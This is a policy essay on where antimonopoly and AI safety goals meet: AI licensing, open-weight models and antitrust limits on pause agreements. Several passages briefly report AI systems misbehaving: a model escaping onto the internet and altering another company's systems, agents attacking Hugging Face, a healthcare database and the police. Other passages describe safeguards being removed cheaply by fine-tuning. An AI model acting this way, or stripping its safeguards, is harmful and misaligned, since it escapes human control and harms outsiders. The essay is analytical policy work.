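The worst example of a licence that protected incumbents also comes from aviation. From 1938 to 1978, a new airline had to persuade the Civil Aeronautics Board that the public needed its service. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic market and approved none. Congress then phased out this economic licence but kept the FAA's separate safety licence. Dozens of new airlines started, and flying continued to get safer. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025.

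A safety licence can therefore coexist with a lot of new competition, as long as officials don't also decide whether the market needs another company. Licensing doesn't fully explain the safety record. *Congress moves at tech pace* also stresses aviation's near-miss reports, which almost always protect the people who file them from discipline.

The July FRONTIER text comes uncomfortably close to the Civil Aeronautics Board's test. It considers a model's protections adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If it brings $50 billion in benefits, it passes. Most safety advocates would be horrified, especially because the people harmed may not get any of the benefits. A new company's similar model, with the same risk, would fail if a verifier counted only the benefits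 it added to those of models already on sale, say $2 billion. The text doesn't clearly require verifiers to count benefits this way, but an established company would have a strong incentive to suggest it. A standard based only on risk would be better for both camps.

**Lost competitors.** The last premise is the weakest for frontier models. If a company needs billions of dollars for chips and electricity, a $20 million licence won't keep it out of the market. The licence could matter much more if training becomes cheap, as Kapoor and Narayanan expected, and the thresholds stay the same.

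The companies' behaviour also gives mixed support to the capture argument. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Anthropic's leaked bill, which Hashim thought reflected the company's business interests more than its stated fears, would have required the government to go to court to block a dangerous model. If Anthropic wanted a licence requirement to keep out competitors, it had a good opportunity to propose one in this bill, which it was circulating privately. The large companies seem at least as interested in weak rules as in rules that only they can afford, and antimonopoly advocates have reason to oppose both.

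### Antimonopoly arguments for approval

Some critics of corporate power want approval before sale because they distrust the companies. In 2023, the managing director of the AI Now Institute warned that licensing could become a box-ticking exercise. The institute later studied the FDA as a possible model. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the agency has the most power before a drug goes on sale, because a company must produce the evidence before it can sell the drug. Regulators have much less leverage once a product is on the market and earning money.

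AI Now also valued the knowledge this process creates. The FDA's demands for evidence helped build a profession of people who could judge drugs without working for the companies that made them. Something similar in AI might take years to develop, but it would make regulators less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, which addresses the second premise of the capture argument.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to a product's purpose. A company tests a blood-pressure pill by measuring its effect on people with high blood pressure. A general-purpose model has no single use, so no trial is equally obvious. AI companies also update their models much more often than drug makers change a pill. An agency would have to decide which updates need new approval, and a company might avoid fixing a safety problem if the fix meant waiting months for approval.

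Public Citizen has unusually long experience with this kind of regulation, as its health research group has spent more than fifty years pressing the FDA to reject or withdraw dangerous drugs. An organisation with that history is likely to try to fight and improve a captured agency, and may be less willing to conclude that the agency shouldn't exist. Public Citizen and Demand Progress's Education Fund had also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration's principle of independent review before development, so both already accept that a regulator should sometimes be able to refuse approval.

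They could still reasonably prefer the SAFE draft to the MONITOR Act. The draft has strong standards and a power to block, but it doesn't require formal approval before every release. Its liability rules should also appeal to them, because developers would have to pay when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this kind of liability would give a developer's other duties consequences, though legislators would still have to turn the principle into a workable legal standard.

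### Official discretion

Officials might be able to control releases even without a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. For example, Bullock describes the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Congress hasn't passed any of the three bills, but a White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

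Informal control should worry antimonopoly advocates more than a well-written licence would. Export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, so officials who use them don't have to show that a model would endanger the public, and courts have little power to review their decisions. A large company can call the White House, but a start-up may not know whom to contact, as Khan's warning about access suggests.

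The July FRONTIER Act had a much more careful procedure. The commerce secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to suspend a model, and could also stop the company from using the model internally. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes.

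This would also have been the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Officials could still have tried to avoid it by claiming a different reason, such as export policy. A more basic weakness for safety was that the bill didn't require anyone to act on a warning. It also gave the new AI regulator no money and no power to demand documents, and it would have let the commerce secretary fire the regulator's head at any time.

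Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard. Monitors could reduce officials' discretion as well as companies' secrecy, because any refusal would have to fit evidence that someone outside the government had seen. A licensing law could go further by listing the only grounds for refusal, setting a deadline for each decision and letting a rejected company appeal. Those rules would have given the 79 airlines a chance of approval, and they would still let an official refuse a model that was likely to escape.

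## Open-weight models

If officials approve a dangerous AI product by mistake, its developer can usually withdraw it. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, because other people have their own copies. Many antimonopoly advocates value open weights for the same reason, since a small company with its own copy can keep using the model without a supplier's permission.

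### What a release allows

People use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's computers, which send back answers. They never receive the model itself, so the developer can watch for suspicious requests, close an account, raise its prices or stop offering the model.

Someone who downloads an open model gets a file of numbers, which they can run on their own or rented computers without telling the developer. They can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records that it can't legally send to an outside company. But fine-tuning can also weaken or erase a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency comes from the same numbers that fine-tuning changes.

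A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry defending open weights, acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Closed models have the opposite problem. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers who had done nothing wrong lost it too.

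### Escaping a supplier

Lina Khan made the best-known antimonopoly case for open weights in July 2024, while she chaired the FTC. She was speaking to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had campaigned against SB 1047 the month before. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she argued that a start-up that begins with a free model can spend its money on its product instead of on training, and that it escapes the "arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", who might suddenly charge much more for access.

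Konwinski describes a real example, an Anthropic policy that could silently make its product's answers worse when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. The policy would not have affected a company running its own copy of an open model.

Khan had three reservations. First, a company might open its models to attract developers, then close them once those developers depended on it. Second, it might publish weights under a licence that forbids using them to compete. Third, criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people without their consent. She took misuse seriously, but the harms she named were much smaller than the ones safety advocates fear most.

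Narechania and Sitaraman are more sceptical. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that open models are a weak substitute for competition because a few companies would still control chips and cloud computing. Those companies could favour their own models or build them into products that people already use. They could also profit from what others release openly. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a service based on the open-source database MongoDB, competing with its developers.

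Open source can even strengthen a dominant company. Google lets anyone use the code of its Android phone operating system, which attracted developers, but Android and Apple's iOS are still the only realistic choices. Meta gave away PyTorch, a tool for building AI models. Because so many academics use it, Meta can easily turn their work into products.

The size of the best open models supports Narechania and Sitaraman's argument. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a start-up would need at least eight just to load the model. Most start-ups would rent those chips, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

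Still, open weights make the cloud market somewhat more competitive. Only companies that OpenAI authorises can host its closed models, but any cloud company can host Kimi K2 if the model's licence allows it. A customer unhappy with Amazon's prices can run the same model on another cloud, though it may have to pay to move its data. Open weights therefore seem to reduce dependence on model developers much more than they reduce dependence on cloud companies.

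### What safety advocates fear and what some of them value

Safety advocates mainly worry that open weights give dangerous abilities to people whom developers cannot monitor or cut off. Dario Amodei set out this concern in the position Anthropic published in July 2026. He was particularly worried about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. In computer security the balance is less clear, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

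The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the defenders' side. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open model to fight off OpenAI's agents, because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. The agents ran on a closed model that OpenAI had failed to control.

Some safety researchers also need weights for their work. To find out whether a model is planning to deceive its user, they may have to record and alter what happens inside it, but a closed model's customers see only its answers. Two organisations that do this kind of research, Goodfire and EleutherAI, signed the industry letter, though this doesn't show that they would publish every model, however dangerous. A developer could also let outside researchers study the weights on its own secure computers, but it would then choose the researchers.

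Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, called open models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that companies have less reason to spend billions on a model if a free one will soon match it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that free software such as Linux didn't stop investment, and that customers will pay for a better model if they think it's worth the price. If Ball is right, open weights would weaken the race between the leading companies, which might appeal to people who want AI to slow down, but would also give many more people powerful models. Safety advocates could reasonably disagree about whether that would make catastrophe less likely.

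### SB 1047 and other people's copies

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was the first major fight over how a safety law should treat open models. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to guard against catastrophes, which would have been difficult for a developer that had already released its model's weights.

The bill's early text was unclear about whether developers had to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, which no developer of an open model could have done. In June 2024, Senator Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li still warned in August that the rule would make programmers afraid to build on models that might disappear, though the amended text no longer justified this fear.

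Responsibility for modified models was a harder problem. Under an August amendment to SB 1047, a company that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model had no duties under the bill. If a start-up had spent $2 million adapting an open model from Meta, and a customer had used the result in a devastating cyberattack, the start-up would not have broken the law, but a court might have asked whether Meta had taken reasonable care to prevent dangerous modifications. A start-up that spent more than $10 million, and used enough computing power, would have become responsible for its own version.

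These amendments protected small companies well, but they left the risk with the original developer, who could avoid it by keeping its weights private. Start-ups could therefore have lost access to free models even though they had no legal duties themselves. How soon this would have happened is uncertain. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold.

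Concern about open models did not lead every critic of corporate power to oppose SB 1047; Economic Security California Action co-sponsored it. SB 53 avoided most of the dispute because it has no shutdown requirement, so a developer can comply and still publish its model's weights.

### Kimi K3

The dispute became much more urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Stout reports that even sceptics thought it roughly matched the best public models of early 2026. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which let companies with more computers serve those customers. This helped K3 spread and illustrated Narechania and Sitaraman's point about who controls computing.

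The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. The White House science adviser said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, using Nvidia servers in Thailand that were subject to export controls. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions.

American companies then rushed to defend open models. On 22 July, 179 start-ups signed a letter against banning Chinese ones. Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the campaign, says the letter claimed nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on such models. Two days later, the industry letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges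 U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

The letter uses antimonopoly language, saying that competition keeps AI's gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". But the signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models, and cloud providers can rent them the computers. The letter doesn't propose equal access to clouds or any limit on their owners' other businesses. An antimonopoly advocate could agree with its main request and still see the letter as an example of dominant companies using openness to their advantage.

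Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that harmless open models were a public good. He wanted tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, and noted that it had never released an open model.

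### Whether government reviews should cover open models

In early August, the Trump administration finished a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it exempted open models made by American companies. Outsiders couldn't check the details because the White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

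In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) called for an end to the exemption. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange to exempt that version from review because Meta was publishing the weights, especially when doing so would make a mistake harder to correct.

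MacCarthy is less convincing about safeguards. Critics say testing an open model's safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. This is true, but the developer of a closed model can notice the abuse and cut off the customer. A better reply is that a review can test what the model can do without its safeguards.

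In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that defends the exemption, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, partly because such models lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026). In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated the overall gap at about a year. K3's performance also suggests that the gap is now short, though the two estimates don't prove that it has halved, because they measure different abilities.

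The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time. Suppose a closed model learns in January to find a new kind of software flaw. If the institute's estimate holds, an open model might do the same between May and August. Software companies could use the closed model to fix many of their flaws before then, but hospitals that rarely update their computers might not be ready. Four to seven months is also far too little time to prepare for a new biological virus.

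The gap between open and closed models may also depend on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Amodei argues that distilling closed models brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, stopping it would give defenders more time, but start-ups would have to wait longer for good free models.

### Whether safeguards survive

Experiments suggest that ordinary safeguards are easy to remove. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 modifying Meta's Llama 2 models. Afterwards, the largest one refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of tests and was about as capable as before. MacCarthy says that removing a model's safeguards can take minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic.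 The model answered, but the test doesn't show that its instructions would work.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, had more success by removing dangerous biology from the training data, so the models never learned it. The protection withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier methods did. However, the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as Kimi K2, and they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them. The method may also suit biology better than hacking, since a model needs a lot of information about how software fails in order to write good software.

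Claims that safeguards are durable also need careful checking. A group led by Xiangyu Qi showed in 2024 that small changes to a test could make a supposedly durable safeguard fail. A developer that tests its own safeguards may therefore overestimate how durable they are.

### Three compromises

| Compromise | What it offers safety advocates | What it offers small companies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
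| Testing before release | Officials can find a danger before copies spread | Models that pass remain free to use | Equally capable open and closed models may get different results |
| A capability threshold | Tests cover dangerous models, however cheap they were to train | Weaker models need no review | The models that start-ups most want may be above it |
| Staged access | Defenders get time to prepare | Approved companies get early access | Someone has to choose those companies |

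A useful test of an open model has to include modified versions. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

A strict test of this kind could amount to a ban on the best open models. Suppose two models can both help someone make a biological weapon once their safeguards are removed. The closed model might pass because its developer monitors users and keeps the safeguards in place, but the open model would fail. The same rule would apply to both developers, but in practice only closed companies such as Anthropic could offer the most capable models. Safety advocates can defend this result because the open model is more dangerous, but antimonopoly advocates have good reason to ask who would benefit.

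A softer rule would count only the danger that a release adds to what people can already download. This would let a developer publish a model about as capable as K3. But small additions accumulate. If each new open model were 5% more capable than the last, ten releases would raise capability by 63%.

**Thresholds.** Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. A threshold based on capability makes more sense here than one based on computing power, because distillation can produce a strong model with relatively little of it. But many start-ups build on the strongest open model they can find instead of training their own, so an exemption for small developers wouldn't help them if K3's successor failed its tests.

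**Staged access.** A developer could give a model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, or never. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its hacking models without the weights, according to The Next Web. With this kind of access, Hugging Face might not have needed a Chinese model. The antimonopoly objection is that Anthropic decides who gets access and could exclude its competitors. An independent body could decide instead, under equal-access rules like those Narechania and Sitaraman want for cloud computing.

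All three compromises also need a way to deal with a foreign developer that ignores them. MacCarthy would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. That could keep a model away from most businesses, but a determined criminal could still copy it from someone abroad. Stout adds that existing sanctions and export laws mostly don't cover free, published files, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. MacCarthy and Amodei think effective control would require China's cooperation. Amodei considers that cooperation possible on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

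### What might change minds

Safety advocates would have less reason to object to open weights if well-funded independent experts repeatedly failed to restore dangerous abilities to a large, modern open model. Even if the safeguards held only for biology, that would matter a lot, because defenders are slowest there. For hacking, safety advocates might ask whether defenders using open models fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Neither result would reassure people who mainly fear a model escaping human control, because more copies mean more people who could run it carelessly.

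Khan's antimonopoly case for open-weight models is strong if companies that build on them pay less and switch cloud providers more often. If those companies still pay most of their revenue to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, open weights do little to reduce the concentration that Narechania and Sitaraman describe, and restricting the most dangerous open models would harm competition less.

A serious attack with a modified open model would probably change minds in both camps, particularly if closed models had refused to help. But investigators might never learn which model the attackers had used, because people can run an open model without leaving a record with its developer. A lack of known attacks is therefore only weak evidence that open models are safe.

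## Antitrust exemptions for agreements to slow AI development

An agreement among the leading AI companies to slow development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also be illegal. Safety advocates think a company in a race has little reason to stop unless its rivals stop too. Antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as one of the clearest offences, and many antimonopoly advocates don't want that to change.

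Asking companies to pause without such an agreement has achieved little. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did (Felstead, 2026). Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wrote *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in response to an essay in which Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

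### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways:

- *Illegal in itself*, or *per se*. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually belong here. Once a plaintiff proves that the agreement exists, the companies' reasons for making it don't matter.
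- *The rule of reason.* For most other agreements, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because the companies agree to stop developing and releasing products. Courts usually treat such limits between competitors as automatically illegal, but they make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about college football on television, the Supreme Court applied the more lenient rule of reason because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, though it still ruled against the NCAA. AI companies would struggle to use this exception, since none of them needs its rivals' help to build a model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) mentions another exception that might suit them better, for kinds of agreement that courts have little experience with.

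Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider whether the pause made people safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so an industry that thought competition too dangerous should ask Congress for an exemption.

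Felstead suggests that judges might treat AI companies more leniently because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who had no dealings with the companies. But the Court rejected the engineers' argument even though most people who cross a bridge didn't hire its engineer either. The size of the danger is a better distinction, but the Court's point that this decision belongs to Congress would still apply.

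### Three companies and a dangerous model

Felstead compares several versions of a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which every developer must pause work on similar models when one model fails a safety test. If companies A, B and C were training similar models and a test showed that A's could help someone make a biological weapon, all three would have to pause.

| | Each company acts alone | All three hire the same auditor | All three sign a pact |
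|---|---|---|---|
| After A's model fails | A stops, and B and C decide for themselves | The auditor tells B and C, whose contracts require them to stop | A tells B and C, which have promised each other to stop |
| Who checks that B has stopped | Perhaps nobody | The auditor | An inspector they have jointly hired |
| If C keeps training | C has broken no promise | C has broken its contract with the auditor | C has broken its promise to A and B |
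| Chance that the pause lasts | Low | Higher | Highest |
| Antitrust risk | Low | Substantial | Highest |

A company that stops alone takes little legal risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Similar behaviour isn't enough to prove one, so its competitors could read about the decision and stop the next day. Anthropic acted alone in November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks to the main training of the company's next model. But its competitors were free to use those weeks to catch up.

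If companies A and B each sign a separate contract with a common auditor, B has promised A nothing. If the auditor is also independent and its tests leave no room for discretion, the companies can reasonably argue for the rule of reason. But B must still stop work if A fails a test, and courts sometimes find a conspiracy among companies that signed separate contracts with the same middleman. Toys "R" Us lost such a case in 2000. It had persuaded toymakers one by one to limit what they sold to discount warehouses, and each had agreed on condition that the others did too. AI developers would probably insist on the same condition, since each gains little by signing if its competitors don't.

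A pact would be the hardest version to defend in court. Its promises, notifications, inspections and penalties would deter C from training in secret, but they would also prove that the companies had an agreement and exactly what its terms were.

Even companies that expected to win might not risk a trial, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose the three companies together have 50 million paying subscribers, and a court finds that a six-month pause reduced the value of each subscription by $2 a month. The subscribers' losses would be $600 million, so the companies would owe $1.8 billion, and the plaintiffs could demand all of it from any one of them.

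### Amodei's request for a waiver

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies coordinate their pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. *Coordination in democracies.* Companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
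3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Together, the first two steps resemble the pact between A, B and C. Letting evaluators in is legal, but if the companies also agreed on a limit, the evaluators' reports would help enforce the agreement and help a plaintiff prove it existed.

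It isn't clear how broad an exemption the companies wanted. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes Amodei as requesting a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver might let competitors compare safety test results, whereas the broad exemption would let them decide together how fast their products improve.

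Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chair of the FTC, distrusted the request because the companies were also asking for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes his view that they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson said this was a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His argument is nearly the same as Lina Khan's warning about regulatory capture, although he and Khan come from opposite parties.

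In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, even if Amodei is sincere.

Hanley and Rao dismissed the request for an exemption as a ruse, but they proposed a structure for AI safety talks between the companies as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Companies can already cooperate on some safety work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead suspects they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators, so clearer rules for safety talks could be useful even if they didn't allow a slowdown.

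### Guidance and narrower exemptions

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI should get special protection from antitrust law. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven anonymous answers. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, and only one was open to an exemption. One respondent said that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance, saying the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

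The experts disagreed about whether existing law can handle safety concerns. Several trusted the rule of reason to separate honest cooperation from collusion. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might bar agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. If so, a court might later ignore agency guidance that encouraged safety cooperation.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sets out several possibilities, none of which would currently protect a full pause:

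| Option | What it does | Would it protect a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Explain how the Justice Department and the FTC judge cooperation between competitors; they withdrew the old ones in December 2024 | Only from those two agencies |
| Business review letter | Tells companies what the Justice Department thinks of a specific plan | Only from the Justice Department |
| Existing law on joint research | Guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses | No, because it excludes agreements to restrict output |
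| A law modelled on cybersecurity rules | Would let competitors exchange information about dangers | No, unless Congress added pauses |

Congress could amend the joint-research law to cover pauses in AI development that respond to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review. This would be much narrower than a general exemption. Companies would still have to show that the danger justified the pause, and they couldn't use the law to agree on prices.

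Guidance would be quicker, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Even if the Justice Department approved the agreement between A, B and C, their subscribers could sue.

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July to give an antitrust exemption to companies that share information about threats. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. An exemption for sharing threat information is easier for antimonopoly advocates to accept than one for agreements to slow development. It would let one company warn another that its model could help make a virus, but it wouldn't let the second company promise to stop training in return.

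### One lawsuit against slowing down and another against carrying on

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says the alleged victims are people who pay for the companies' services.

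As Stan explains, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and Sam Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or legislation as acceptance. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

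Collusion is illegal even when it happens in public. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed coupon inserts for newspapers, after its managers used a conference call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war. But the subscribers have to show that the AI companies agreed to slow down. "Working with" a competitor could just mean comparing safety tests, and the complaint includes no internal documents that show more. The subscribers don't claim that the companies invented their fears, but sincere fears won't be a defense if a court treats the alleged agreement as illegal in itself.

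The claim about the waiver is troubling even if the rest of the case is sound. If asking for permission counts as evidence of guilt, companies have a reason to coordinate quietly or to avoid discussing safety with each other at all.

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November because the companies hadn't stopped. They asked a California judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The complaint lists AI agents' attacks on outsiders, including a break-in at an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The plaintiffs consider five practices unlawful, including letting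 AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | Subscribers' lawsuit | Nonprofits' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The companies agreed to slow down | The companies are still developing dangerous models |
| Law | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | California's Unfair Competition Law |
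| How it uses executives' statements | Calls to slow down show an agreement | Warnings of disaster show that they know the danger |
| Main order sought | End the agreement | Stop developing and deploying new models |

Both lawsuits could succeed, since a company that stops because a judge orders it to isn't conspiring with its competitors. But the five companies couldn't safely settle the second case by promising each other to stop, because antitrust law also applies to private settlements.

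The nonprofits face serious obstacles. California generally lets private plaintiffs use this law only if they have lost money or property, though its Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff to counter a threat to its mission. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry without a law that defines which models are too dangerous.

Public Citizen's lawsuit seeks an order to stop, even though such an order would reduce competition in new models at least as much as a pact would. Whether or not the lawsuit succeeds, this suggests that the group can accept less competition between developers as long as a court imposes the limit. Suing is also much stronger evidence of commitment than signing a letter.

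The lawsuit is also good evidence of cooperation. One of Public Citizen's fellow plaintiffs is the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, and their lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has worked with Encode on OpenAI's restructuring. But the plaintiffs' stated reasons have little to do with monopoly. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) emphasises biological weapons and cyberattacks, as a consumer group might with any dangerous product. Antimonopoly specialists could sympathise with these concerns and still oppose a freeze.

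### A slowdown required by law

A law that required companies to slow down would remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but, as of June, the least likely in the near term. AI companies wouldn't need a waiver to campaign together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly petition the government, even for laws that reduce competition.

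Congress would have to set the limit or tell an agency to set it. A law that merely invited the companies to negotiate a limit would in effect be an antitrust exemption.

A law could also preserve more competition than a pact. Suppose it required a developer to stop work on any model that failed a government test for biological weapons risk until the developer fixed the problem. If A's model failed, B and C could continue as long as theirs passed. A would lose time and perhaps customers, and B would benefit from having been more careful. Under the pact, A's failure would stop B too, so B would gain much less from its caution.

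A general limit on progress is harder to make fair. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure of ability, and a challenger's scores 80. If the law lets each improve by 10% a year, their scores after three years will be about 133 and 106, so the gap will have grown from 20 points to about 27. If the law instead bans any model that scores above 110 until better safeguards exist, the leader will soon have to stop, and the challenger can catch up. Antimonopoly advocates should therefore prefer a ceiling on ability to a limit on the rate of improvement. Safety advocates might like a ceiling too, but if the government raised it, several companies waiting just below it could start a fierce race.

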